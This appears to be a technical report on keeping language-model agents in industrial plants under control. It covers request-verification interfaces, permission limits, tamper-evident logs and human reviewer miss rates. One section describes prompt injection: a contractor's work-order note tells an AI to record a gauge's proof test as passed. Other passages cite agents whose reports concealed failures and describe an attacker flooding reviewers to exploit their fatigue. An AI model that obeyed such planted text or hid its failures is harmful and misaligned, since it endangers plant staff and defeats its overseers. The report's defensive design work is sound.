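Bahrpeyma and Reichelt conclude that current language models have not been shown to match trained numerical controllers where control is safety-critical, decentralised and bound by strict deadlines. They don't claim that this is impossible, and would accept a language model in the adaptive layer if it met the same requirements. The evidence either way is limited because almost all the manufacturing work they scored was tested only in simulation, and none covered all three layers.

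In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that any safe deployment of a language-model agent needs three separately certified layers, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. Before the agent observes the world, a user layer can check whether a request is authorised and follows policy. Once sensor data arrive, an operational layer can check whether the system is certified for the current conditions. While the equipment moves, a functional layer can keep it within physical limits.

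If the agent receives a request to fill the tank, the user layer would check who sent it, the operational layer whether the gauge works and nobody is cleaning the tank, and the functional layer whether the level is approaching 3.68 m. Bensalem and colleagues calculate the probability of a safe run as a product:

P(safe) = p_user × p_operational × p_functional

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier layers having worked correctly. If each is 0.99, the product is about 0.97. That is lower than any single value because each layer checks something different and all three must be right, so none can back up another. The supervisor and the trip, by contrast, both guard against the same overflow, so either can prevent it if the other fails.

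The argument for exactly three layers is weaker than the title suggests. Bensalem and colleagues concede that certification in a single layer is logically possible. They also count one program that makes the three checks in sequence, such as a PLC program that checks the sender, the gauge and the level, as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. On that definition, hardly any working design could count against their claim. The remaining argument, about auditing, is sensible, since inspectors can more easily test separate layers and estimate their failure rates.

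Their proof also assumes that physical safety can't be settled in advance without limits too strict for practical use, which isn't always true. Suppose the tank's only supply is a vessel that holds 1 m³, and a person may refill and release it only when the tank is below 3.00 m. The level can then never exceed 3.50 m, so it doesn't need monitoring during filling. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that a physical failure remains possible after the operational check, so it applies only to hazards that engineers have not designed out.

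Bahrpeyma and Reichelt divide a factory's controllers into three layers by speed and task, and put AI in two of them. Bensalem and colleagues also propose three layers, but theirs divide the checks on an agent by when the information arrives, so the shared number of layers alone doesn't mean the proposals confirm each other. The user layer in Bensalem and colleagues' proposal would do almost nothing for a learned controller that only ever sets the inflow.

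### Why a supervisor is not a safety function

Like the trip, the supervisor closes a valve when the tank level is high. But according to *Certified Control* (2021), such a monitor can be trusted only if engineers isolate it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. The tank's supervisor shares a gauge, a valve and a PLC with the ordinary control system, and anyone who may edit the PLC's program can change the supervisor's limit from 3.68 m to 3.86 m. No one has assigned the supervisor a SIL or proof-tested it.

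The supervisor can still make the plant safer by reducing demands on the trip. Suppose the learned controller drives the level toward 3.80 m once a month and the supervisor stops it every time, unless the supervisor itself has failed. At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the lowest rate that HSE accepts for ordinary control, the supervisor fails about once in eleven years. After such a failure, the next rise in level reaches the trip, and staff find and repair the fault. The supervisor therefore cuts demands on the trip from twelve a year to about one in eleven years. Without it, each hidden failure of the trip leads to one overflow, and at about 0.018 failures a year that is one overflow in 57 years. With it, demands are rare enough that the overflow frequency is again the demand rate times the trip's PFDavg, 0.088 × 8.8 × 10⁻³ ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about one overflow in 1,300 years.

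That estimate depends on the repair, because the monthly demands on the trip return if operators only reset it and restart the learned controller. It also depends on staff noticing takeovers, since a supervisor that works well can hide the fact that the controller is getting worse. If takeovers rise from one a month to one a day and the supervisor then fails, the trip will be needed within a day, perhaps before anyone has found the fault.

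A company can turn the supervisor into a safety function, but only if it treats everything from the gauge to the valve as part of that function. The supervisor would need its own specification, a safety controller, proof tests and a calculated PFDavg. It would in effect become a second trip at 3.68 m, with a gauge and valve separate from the first trip's.

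## Requests in place of direct write access

A supervisor works well for a learned controller that sends the same kind of number every second. But the agent in the example plant acts perhaps a few dozen times a day, in four business systems, and no single switching rule covers moving a job order, sending a robot and raising the tank's level. The plant can instead remove the agent's write access and let it send requests. A request is a structured proposal for a change, which the plant's own software checks before executing anything.

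### What a narrow interface admits

Suppose a rush order arrives and the agent tries to raise the liquid level in the tank. With direct access, it would write a new number into the PLC variable that holds the level setpoint. A PLC without its own limits would accept 3.90 as readily as 3.20, or even 320 if the agent sent the value in centimetres instead of metres.

The safer alternative is a named method, a small program on the plant's side that an outside component can call but can't change. For the tank, it might be called "request level setpoint". The agent supplies a value, a unit, a batch number and a reason, and the method checks its preconditions before it writes to the variable. The interface is narrow if the method accepts only what its designers have listed.

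| What the interface limits | Rule for the level setpoint | A request it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Change the level setpoint and nothing else | Open the inlet valve |
| Range | 2.00 to 3.40 m | 3.90 m |
| Frequency | Two changes an hour, each of 0.20 m at most | A third change within ten minutes |
| Duration | The setpoint returns to 3.00 m after four hours | A permanent change |
| Plant state | Automatic filling, nobody cleaning the tank, trip not bypassed | 3.20 m while a technician tests the trip |

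An agent that switched the setpoint between 2.80 and 3.00 m every minute would stay within the range but still wear out the control valve, so the plant also needs the frequency limit. The time limit prevents a setpoint raised for one rush order from staying in force for months. The plant state matters because 3.40 m is harmless on a normal day, but when the trip is bypassed, only ordinary control keeps the liquid below the rim.

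NE 194, the interface for outside controllers, also checks values against limits, but it is meant for an application that stays connected and keeps sending setpoints, whereas a request is a single event. The safety controller should offer no request methods.

### Sending data out without a way back in

The agent needs the tank's level to plan. Reading it from the PLC would require a connection into the control network, and in common industrial protocols a connection that can read variables can often write them too. NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) avoids this by adding a second data path alongside the existing control system, which stays unchanged. NAMUR recommendation NE 175 describes the concept, and four more describe its parts, including NE 177 on the security of outgoing data and NE 178 on incoming requests.

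NE 177 defines three security zones. The first, core process control, contains the PLCs and operator screens. The other two contain monitoring and optimisation software, with one zone on the company's premises and the other elsewhere, for example in the cloud. A security gateway passes data out of the first zone and, according to NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021), has no path for data to return.

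The strictest gateway is a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, for instance because one end has only a light source and the other only a light detector. Some developers build diodes in software using OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's standard for exchanging plant data. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) caution in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that strict one-way flow is difficult to enforce with OPC UA's publish-subscribe mode.

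CISA also prefers that plants push data out to AI systems, but it accepts a broker, a server between the two networks that passes the data on, as an alternative. For data going to business networks, it recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which hold outgoing data so that the company can check it. It advises sending only the values or summaries that the AI system needs. The bottling plant might export the level, the inflow and the batch number every ten seconds, but not its network plans or logic diagrams, which CISA describes as highly valuable to attackers.

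With one-way export, the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. If the export fails after a reading of 2.60 m, the agent may keep planning with that value while the tank fills to 3.00 m. Each reading therefore needs a time stamp, and each request should include the reading it relies on so that the plant's software can compare that reading with the current level.

### The write path in NE 178

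With one-way export alone, the agent can only monitor the plant. The recommendation NE 178, Verification of Request, adds a controlled way for it to request changes. A summary published by the trade fair Valve World Expo describes a fixed sequence of processing steps, divided between the monitoring software and core process control. The table applies these steps to an agent's request to raise the level setpoint from 3.00 to 3.20 m.

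| Step | What the plant's software establishes | The agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who is asking, and whether they may ask for this | The certificate is the agent's, and its role includes level setpoints |
| Verification | Whether the request is complete and valid | Value, unit, batch number, reason and time are present |
| Mapping | Which variables in the control system it concerns | "Tank level" stands for one setpoint variable in the tank's PLC |
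| Acceptance | Whether the plant is ready for the change | Automatic filling is on, an operator is present, no alarm is active |
| Mapping verification | Whether the resulting values are plausible | 3.20 m is within the range, and the step is no more than 0.20 m |
| Execution | Whether the change has taken effect | The software writes 3.20 m and reads the variable back |
| Feedback | What the requester may know about the result | "Executed", or a reason for refusal |

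A refusal at any step ends the request. Mapping also hides the PLC's variable names from the agent, which can't request a variable that isn't on the plant's list. If engineers later replace the PLC, they update the list and don't change the agent. Acceptance comes late in the sequence because the plant's state can change while a request is waiting.

Zhao and colleagues built the complete sequence on one industrial PC and connected it to a laboratory plant made of interchangeable modules. They count six steps before the final write because they include a queue between mapping and acceptance, where requests wait in order of priority until the control system is ready. A request arrives as a call to an OPC UA method, and the system looks up the sender's role. In their example, one operator may adjust flow rates on a module but not the speed of its motor.

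The team tried one valid request and seven invalid cases. The system set a stirring motor to 700 revolutions per minute as requested. It rejected an unknown user, an operator without the necessary rights, a request with no description, an undefined type of change, a change requested while key staff were absent and a value outside its range. It also correctly reported an empty queue. People triggered all eight cases by hand, so the tests show that each check worked once, but not how the system handles an agent that sends many slightly odd requests.

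NE 178 prescribes the steps and leaves their content to the plant. A complete sequence with poor rules protects very little. Zhao and colleagues' sample rule for the motor permits any speed up to 2,000 rpm and has no lower limit, so a request for −500 rpm would pass. Their sample rule for descriptions requires only that the field isn't empty, so a single letter would pass. These rules are illustrations, but a company in a hurry could easily copy them.

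Valve World Expo explains that the requester should learn the status of its request without learning about the plant's internal systems. In the laboratory tests, however, one refusal included the detail that key personnel were absent, which is as useful to an intruder waiting for an unattended plant as it is to an engineer. "Plant not ready" would be safer, but an agent that gets no reason may keep trying variations of its request. The plant could instead return a short code from a fixed list and keep the details in its own records.

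The recommendation is also new. In December 2025, PI, an association for industrial communication standards, was still seeking specialists for a working group (*Call for Experts NOA Verification of Request*). Companies will therefore have to write much of the software and most of the rules themselves, or buy one of the proprietary products.

### The water-tank prototype

Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* describes a smaller prototype that uses a single rule about the plant's state. The prototype applied NE 178 to a water tank while the recommendation was still a draft. The tank has an inlet valve, an outlet valve, a level sensor and a controller that keeps the level between a minimum and a maximum. Each valve appears in OPC UA as a true-or-false variable, so any program with write access could open or close it in one step, regardless of the water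 level.

The prototype puts two servers between the requester and those variables, and the requester can only ask to open or close the inlet valve. In Pakala and Diedrich's scenario, the water supply has to be shut off, possibly for good, and the requester asks for the inlet to be closed. They add the condition that the tank must then hold more than the average of its minimum and maximum, presumably as a reserve. If the limits were 10 and 90 units, the tank would have to hold more than 50.

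Suppose the level is 62. The requester uses a certificate to obtain an access token, a temporary digital pass, and sends a request with a description, a priority and a time. The verification server checks that this requester may send this type of request and translates it into an instruction to close valve 0041. The second server, the automation server, looks up the address of the valve's variable. It accepts the request because this scenario needs no staff on site. It then reads the level and closes the valve because 62 is above 50. The reply "implemented" returns through the verification server, because the requester and the automation server never communicate directly. At a level of 45, the automation server would refuse, and the inlet would stay open.

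The requester doesn't need the level or the rule. The automation server reads the level just before acting, so old data on the requester's side can't cause a wrong decision. With a raw write, the requester would have to check the level itself.

A method's name should cover everything the method does, but the prototype closes both valves when asked to close the inlet. This keeps the remaining water in the tank, which may be the intention, but a requester that asked only about the inlet would not expect the outlet to close. In the bottling plant, the same side effect would cut off the packaging line.

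The reply "implemented" means only that the server has written the variables, because Pakala and Diedrich assume the equipment follows them without errors. A real inlet valve can stick open, so the plant should confirm the change with a position switch or the flow meter before reporting success.

The midpoint rule would also be dangerous if applied to the wrong process. Refusing to close the inlet at a low level makes sense for the water tank, where the concern is running dry. For the bottling plant's corrosive liquid, closing the inlet is the safe action, and a leak might make it necessary at any level. Because a request interface can reject requests, neither the trip nor an operator's emergency stop should ever depend on one.

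Zhao and colleagues criticise the prototype for omitting the queue and for giving little detail on how the automation server works. They also question why the verification server should know the whole structure of the plant. Outside requesters reach that server first, so an intruder who took it over would also learn the plant's structure.

### Late, repeated and half-finished requests

A request can pass every check and still do harm because it arrives late, arrives twice or is only partly carried out. Zhao and colleagues store waiting requests on disk so that a power cut doesn't erase them, but after a two-hour outage, the plant might carry out changes that made sense two hours earlier. Their sample valid request has a creation time of 19:00:00, and the system confirmed receipt at 19:13:28. Someone probably typed in the creation time by hand, but none of the sample rules compares it with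 the time of receipt. At full inflow, the bottling plant's tank goes from empty to overflowing in 400 seconds, about half the gap between those two times.

Each request needs an expiry time, perhaps one minute for a level setpoint and a day for a purchase order. The plant's software has to check the expiry time immediately before executing the request, because the request may expire while it waits in the queue.

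When a reply gets lost, the agent sends a duplicate request. This does no harm if the request gives an absolute value, since setting the level to 3.20 m twice has the same result as setting it once. Relative changes are riskier, and Zhao and colleagues mention a 30% change as one their system can process. If the agent asked for 30% more speed from the motor at 700 rpm and the plant executed the request four times, the speed would reach 700 × 1.3⁴ ≈ 1,999 rpm, just inside the sample limit of 2,000.

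Some actions have no absolute form, so repeating the request repeats the action. For example, a transport job sent twice moves two robots. Usually, the requester gives each request its own number and reuses that number when it retries. The plant stores the numbers and returns the earlier result if one repeats. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the plant's side assigns the number on receipt, so a retry would look like a new request.

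When one request changes several values, the plant has to make all the changes or none, as both NE 178 prototypes do. A sample rule in Zhao and colleagues keeps two materials in the ratio 1:3 and limits pump A to less than 20 kW and pump B to less than 30 kW. If flow were proportional to power and both pumps were alike, raising pump A to 12 kW would require 36 kW from pump B, more than its limit allows. The system should then leave both pumps as they are, because changing pump A alone would spoil the mixture.

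Approving several changes together doesn't guarantee that they all arrive. If the connection fails after the first write, pump A has its new value while pump B still has its old one. Cancelling the first change would not undo the wrong mixture, so it is better to send all the values to a holding area in the PLC first. Once the last one has arrived, the PLC adopts them all in the same cycle.

Business systems from different makers rarely share such a mechanism. When the agent reacts to the vibration alarm on the inlet pump, it requests linked changes in all four systems. If the MES rejects the request to move the filling, the other three changes make no sense. Each system could hold its change as a reservation for one minute and make it final only when all four have accepted, with the reservations lapsing otherwise.

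Rate limits have to cover more than one kind of action. An agent might stay within a limit of two setpoint changes an hour and still open 500 work orders, or fill the queue so that an engineer's request has to wait. The plant can limit requests by type, by machine and in total, and reserve part of the queue for people. It should also count refusals. An agent that receives five refusals in ten minutes may be testing how much the rules permit, and the interface should stop accepting its requests until someone has reviewed the refusals.

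### What the agent may do in each business system

NE 178 covers changes to process control, but the same pattern also works for higher-level systems. For each system, the plant can sort actions into four groups: what the agent may read, what it may propose to a person, what it may commit when software finds the request within limits, and what it may never touch. The following is one possible division for the bottling plant.

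| System | Read | Propose to a person | Commit within limits | Never touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Orders, stock, delivery dates | Purchase orders | Move a delivery date by up to two days, once per order | Supplier bank details, payments, user accounts |
| MES | Schedule, recipes, job responses | A new version of a recipe | Reorder jobs within a shift; level setpoint from 2.00 to 3.40 m | Approved recipes, liquid densities, quality results |
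| WMS | Pallet positions, robot jobs | Closing or reopening an aisle | Up to 40 transport jobs an hour on existing routes | Routes near fire exits, robot speed limits, goods receipts |
| CMMS | Service history, spare parts | Postponing a service | Open up to five work orders a day | Closing work orders, proof-test dates and results, bypass permits |

The agent gets more freedom to open work orders than to close them, because opening one adds protection. An unnecessary work order wastes an hour of a technician's time, but a wrongly closed one can leave a broken gauge in service. For the same reason, AI may add stops but not cancel them. The freedom to open work orders still has a limit, since fifty unnecessary ones would keep technicians from the necessary ones.

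These limits have to be enforced outside the agent. If they are only in its instructions, the agent may misread or ignore them, and its account will still allow the forbidden action. Ordinary user roles are often too broad, because a role such as "maintenance planner" usually covers both opening and closing work orders. The plant can put a gateway in front of the CMMS that lets the agent open work orders but provides no method for closing them. The agent also needs its own account so that the gateway can apply different rules to it. CISA recommends that logs also distinguish AI identities from ordinary user and machine accounts.

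The division slows some work. An agent that has to propose every purchase order will sometimes wait until Monday for approval to order a part it identified on Friday. Companies can move an action from one column to another as they gain experience, but they should do so one action at a time, because giving the agent a broader role in the CMMS to save one approval would also give it many other permissions.

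### CERN's planned commands and Siemens' orchestration layer

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model assistant that would start with read access and gain very little beyond it. The assistant is meant for the people who operate one detector in the ALICE experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The detector signals when particles have collided, and the experiment can't record physics data without it. In the pilot, the assistant would run on an isolated network and only read measurements, alarm histories and approved documents.

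Later, the assistant would gain a small set of "Quick Commands". Each is a procedure that experts have approved in advance, with bounded parameters. One example is resetting certain circuit boards under known safe conditions. Developers can test each command separately. The assistant may suggest a command and show the low-level operations behind it, but an operator with the right role has to start it. The command service then checks the detector's current state and blocks the command if, for example, a conflicting alarm is active.

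These checks resemble authorisation and acceptance in NE 178, but the assistant can't complete an action by itself, whereas NE 178 allows a request to pass through without a person. The CERN plan also allows a narrower range of commands, because the operator presses a button for a fixed procedure. This suits a detector whose common faults have known remedies, but a factory that reschedules its jobs every day would need too many buttons. Mermer and colleagues report no results yet, so it is too early to say how often the commands would help or how often the checks would block a useful one.

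Siemens sells software based on a related idea. According to Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer*, the software checks every AI suggestion against the machine's state, interlocks, permissions and plant rules before anything reaches a PLC, and resolves conflicts between AI systems. In *The Industrial Orchestration Layer*, Breu (2026) compares it to a firewall combined with a translator. Breu says it also logs every decision, can undo software updates and leaves final decisions to operators. Both texts come from Siemens, and neither contains test results.

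The list of checks is sensible and close to NE 178. But Breu also wants the layer to improve production by itself, for instance by shortening procedures within allowable limits when a rush order comes in. Software that both makes and checks proposals is more complicated than software that only checks them, and its own proposals may not get an independent check. A buyer should ask which part accepts or rejects requests, whether that part contains AI, and how it handles a request that arrives twice or ten minutes late.

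### Instructions hidden in a work order

All these designs begin by establishing who sent a request, which doesn't help if a legitimate sender has been misled. Suppose a contractor's note in the CMMS describes a repair to the inlet pump and ends with an instruction for any AI system to record the level gauge's proof test as passed. The agent reads the note as part of its routine work. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and can't reliably distinguish them, so it may follow the contractor's instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the risks specific to AI. The resulting request would come from the agent's account, with a valid certificate and a plausible reason.

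In the design of Zhao and colleagues, requests from an optimiser installed on the gateway skip the first check, because only the system's manager can replace the optimiser. That is reasonable for a conventional program. But an outsider can change a language model's behaviour without replacing the model, and authentication can't detect the change, so the plant should check the model's requests like any others.

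Pakala and Diedrich's verification server interprets each request's description to work out which valve it concerns, and this step needs similar care. With two request types, a simple lookup is enough. If a company used a language model to interpret free text at this step, a hidden sentence that steers the agent could also steer the server.

One defence is to keep such text away from the model. Mermer and colleagues propose filtering their assistant's inputs and outputs and letting it search only documents that experts have approved. Expert approval works for a collection of manuals but less well for a CMMS, where technicians and contractors write new notes every day. A filter will also miss some wordings.

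A stronger defence is to have a model without tools read the contractor's note and fill in a form with fixed fields: a machine number, a fault code from a list of forty and a date. The agent that has the tools sees only the form. The hidden sentence could still cause a wrong fault code, but it can't reach the agent as an instruction. The plant loses any information the form has no field for, such as a remark that the pump smells of burning.

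The plant can also limit the agent's permissions to its current task. While the agent deals with a vibration alarm on the inlet pump, the gateway accepts requests about that pump and the jobs that depend on it, and refuses requests about the warehouse. This works only if something other than the agent, such as the alarm system, sets the task.

The narrow interface helps even when these defences fail, because a manipulated agent can do no more than its permissions allow. The contractor's sentence has no effect if the gateway has no method for recording proof tests. If the sentence instead led the agent to request a level of 3.90 m, the range check would reject the request. But a request for 3.40 m would pass, so designers should set each limit on the assumption that an attacker will one day use the full range it allows.

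### Small permissions in four systems

Limits on single requests are easier to set than limits on the combined effect of several. In the example plant, a technician needs the tank to be idle for four hours once a year to test the trip. The agent has no rights over the test, but it can bring delivery dates forward by up to two days in the ERP system and reorder jobs within a shift in the MES. If it uses both permissions to keep production high, the tank may be busy whenever the technician comes, even though every request is within its limits. The technician then puts the test off for another week, although nobody intended to cancel it.

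If this continued for a year, the interval between tests would double. The trip's PFDavg would rise from 8.8 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 17,520 / 2 ≈ 1.75 × 10⁻², which is only SIL 1. With one demand every ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 570 years instead of once in 1,100.

Many companies pay a supplier only if the invoice matches both a purchase order in the ERP system and a record that the goods arrived. An agent that could both create the order and book the delivery in the WMS could make the company pay for pallets that never came. Accountants have long guarded against a similar problem by giving the two tasks to different people, and the permission table likewise doesn't let the agent book goods receipts.

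Reviewing every combination of actions isn't practical. An agent with 20 permitted actions would have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring their order. Designers can more easily start from the results they want to prevent, such as an untested trip, a technician working among moving robots or a payment without a delivery. For each one, they look for a condition that has to be met before it can happen and make sure the agent can't change that condition. For the trip, the PLC could block new batches once the test is overdue, and only the safety engineer could change the due date. The tank would then be idle on the day after the deadline, however tightly the agent filled the schedule.

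Dividing the work among four agents with one system each helps less than it seems to, because agents that exchange messages can still produce the same combination of requests, and text hidden in one system can reach the others. A shared gateway for all four systems can compare the requests and block one that would send robots into an aisle where a work order has just sent a technician. But the gateway needs current data from every system, and each rule that spans two systems makes the gateway harder to test. The plant should therefore limit such rules to combinations that could hurt someone, and rely on each robot's own scanner to stop the robot if the gateway makes a mistake.

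## Logs, human approval and revocation

Automatic checks can't catch every mistake. Suppose a vibration alarm comes from a conveyor motor on the packaging line, but the agent attributes it to the tank's inlet pump. The work order and the linked changes to the schedule, the robots' jobs and the delivery date are all within the agent's limits, but they are based on the wrong diagnosis. Each business system records its own change, but none records why the agent made it or that the four changes belong together. To reconstruct what happened, the plant needs a common log, which the gateway writes as each request passes through.

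| Field | Example entry | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI identity | The agent's own account | Whether the agent or a planner moved the job |
| Task | Alarm 8841, the same number in all four systems | Which changes belong together |
| Inputs | Alarm text, machine list, level reading with its time | Whether the agent had wrong data or misread correct data |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model and its standing instructions | Whether the fault began with last week's update |
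| Request | Move filling job 512 to 07:00 tomorrow | What the agent asked for |
| Checks | Role, range and plant state passed under rule set 14 | Whether a rule failed or was missing |
| Approver | Shift planner, after 9 seconds | Whether anyone had time to read the request |
| Effect | The MES confirms the new start time | Whether the change took place |
| Time | 14:03:22, from a clock that all systems share | Which event came first |

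CISA recommends a time-stamped audit trail of an AI system's inputs and outputs. Because the agent has its own account, one search finds every change it made. If it shared a planner's account, someone would have to ask the planner which of last week's changes were hers.

A language model can answer the same input differently, so rerunning it may not reproduce a mistake. The log therefore has to contain the model's output and the text it was working from. In the assistant that Mermer and colleagues propose for CERN, each retrieved passage carries its document's identifier, version and time stamp, so an expert can check whether a bad suggestion came from an outdated procedure.

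Times from different systems are comparable only if their clocks agree. Suppose a work order closes an aisle at 14:03:00 and the WMS sends a robot into it 40 seconds later. If the WMS clock is a minute slow, the dispatch is logged at 14:02:40 and looks legitimate because it appears to precede the closure. If each clock can be wrong by up to e seconds, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times differ by more than 2e.

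### A log that the agent can't edit

A misled agent with write access to the log could remove the evidence of what it did, and an agent assigned to clear out old records could do so by accident. The agent's own account of its work cannot replace the log. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions. That check works only if the agent cannot alter the raw record.

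Even the gateway should only be able to add entries to the log. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an entry invalidates all later codes. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate the codes or delete the latest entries, so the gateway should also send the newest code to a separate computer every minute. In the water-tank prototype by Pakala and Diedrich, the requester and both servers each keep a list of requests and replies, so comparing the lists would also expose an entry that one of them had lost or altered.

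A log limits harm only if someone or something acts on it. If an engineer reads it every Monday, a wrong recipe value stays in force for three and a half days on average before anyone notices. If an agent sends 30 requests a day, the engineer also has 210 to read each week. Software should therefore search the log continuously. It can, for example, compare setpoint changes in the PLC with the requests in the log and with operators' entries. A change that matches neither means something has bypassed the interface, and the gateway can then restrict the agent to read-only access until a person finds the cause. CISA also suggests statistical checks for unusual outputs, and performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to systems without AI.

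### How often reviewers miss a harmful request

Companies often rely on human approval for requests that fixed rules can't judge. An approval step can fail, like a gauge or a valve, and its failure rate belongs in the calculation. Suppose the company runs ten plants like the example, whose agents together send 300 requests a day. One request in 500 is harmful although it has passed the automatic checks, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones. The number that get through each year is:

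300 × 365 × (1 / 500) × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 44

Together, the agents send 219 harmful requests a year, so raising the reviewer's catch rate by one percentage point would catch about two more of them. Reviewers also refuse good requests by mistake. If this one refuses 2% of good requests, it will make about six wrong refusals a day, compared with one correct refusal every two days.

Recent figures from software development suggest that 80% is optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the AI company's programming agent. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission prompts displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 13.6% refusal rate, about 189 harmful requests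 a year would get through in the bottling company.

An automatic check, itself an AI component, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so people and software seem to share some causes of failure.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that weren't theirs. A planner who knows the packaging line may do much better than they did. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, but most of those are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

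Such results are partly explained by automation bias, which is accepting an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue, which is losing attention after many prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, while others misread evidence of the fault. The work order for the wrong pump is similarly hard to notice because every field in it is valid. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a request is sound.

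### Making approvals easier to judge

*Looks Fine to Me* also includes interviews with 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they checked less after repeated successes. The company's reviewers would see about 500 requests for each harmful one, so they would have ample opportunity to form the same habit.

The wording of an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage by AI agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Adding detail is not enough to solve this. In the user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants given a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors that had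 large effects.

For the bottling plant, "job 512, start 07:00" is a poor approval prompt. A better one would read "Filling moves to tomorrow morning, when a technician has booked the tank for its proof test." The reviewer should also approve or reject the four linked changes together. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. This suggests that people read the plans, but not necessarily that they detect more harm in them, since many of the rejections may be matters of taste.

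Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before they learn the agent's. Here, the reviewer would get the vibration data first and name the machine. If she chose the conveyor motor and the agent chose the inlet pump, the disagreement would expose the mistake. This would take too long to do for every request but could suit the few with serious consequences. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to have no stake in approval. A production manager with an output target, for instance, shouldn't decide whether to postpone a service.

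A company can measure its reviewers' miss rate with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. The gateway occasionally inserts a harmful request that it will never execute, and records whether the reviewer refuses it. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. That corresponds to between 24 and 72 missed harmful requests a year. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate the catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge individual employees.

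### Why fewer approvals can be safer

Reading 300 requests at one minute each takes five hours, and the reviewer gets worse along the way. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything up to a capacity C. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. For the nth request of the day:

catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

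A single reviewer with a capacity of 50 who reviewed all 300 daily requests would catch 39% of the harmful ones, and about 135 harmful requests a year would get through. If automatic rules instead selected the 60 riskiest requests, and these included 80% of the harmful ones, the reviewer would catch 98% of the harmful requests among the 60. Only about 47 a year would then get through, although 240 requests a day would have no human review. Reviewing everything would be better if the 60 contained less than about 39% of the harmful requests.

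Turan tested the idea on 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them chosen to be difficult. With the same capacity, the share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 22%, when 72% of all actions went to the reviewer, compared with 39% when every action did. No human reviewers took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's testers also got worse with more prompts, but their catch rate started at 17%, not 100%, so the catch rates in Turan's model are probably too high.

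An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let a harmful action through in 40% of cases after 50 harmless ones. A policy that sent only 26% stopped the harmful action until the attacker used about 100 harmless ones. In the plant, text hidden in a work order could make the agent flood the reviewer with requests, which is another reason to limit their rate.

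Reviewers also need a common standard. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Agreement among the three sets of labels was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human reviewers may agree more or less than that, but a plant should write down what its reviewers must refuse.

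### Who should accept a request

CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. By contrast, NE 178, the NAMUR recommendation on requests, calls for efforts to automate acceptance and avoid human interference, according to Pakala and Diedrich, who worked from published details of the draft. Valve World Expo likewise describes recommendations returning to the control system "in a highly automated manner".

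The two positions differ less than they seem to. The plant's engineers write the rules for automatic acceptance, so people still decide, but in advance and for a whole class of requests. The acceptance step can also require staff to be present. CISA asks for limits on unattended control but doesn't rule it out. Where AI changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in.

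A rule covers only the situations its author anticipated, whereas an operator may notice something unexpected, such as a burning smell from the pump. But a rule applies to the 300th request exactly as it did to the first. Whether to use a rule or human approval should therefore depend on the action.

| Action | Who or what should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level setpoint between 2.00 and 3.40 m | Automatic rules | Fixed limits settle the question, and the change expires after four hours |
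| Transport job on an existing route | Automatic rules | There are up to 40 an hour, and each robot's scanner still protects people |
| Inflow setpoint from a learned controller | The supervisor | A person can switch the controller on or off but can't judge a value every second |
| New version of a recipe | A person, after automatic checks | Rules can't tell whether the recipe is right, and a mistake affects every later batch |
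| Reopening an aisle | A person who has looked into it | The WMS may not know that a technician is still there |
| New PLC program | An engineer, after tests | A fault may appear only months later |

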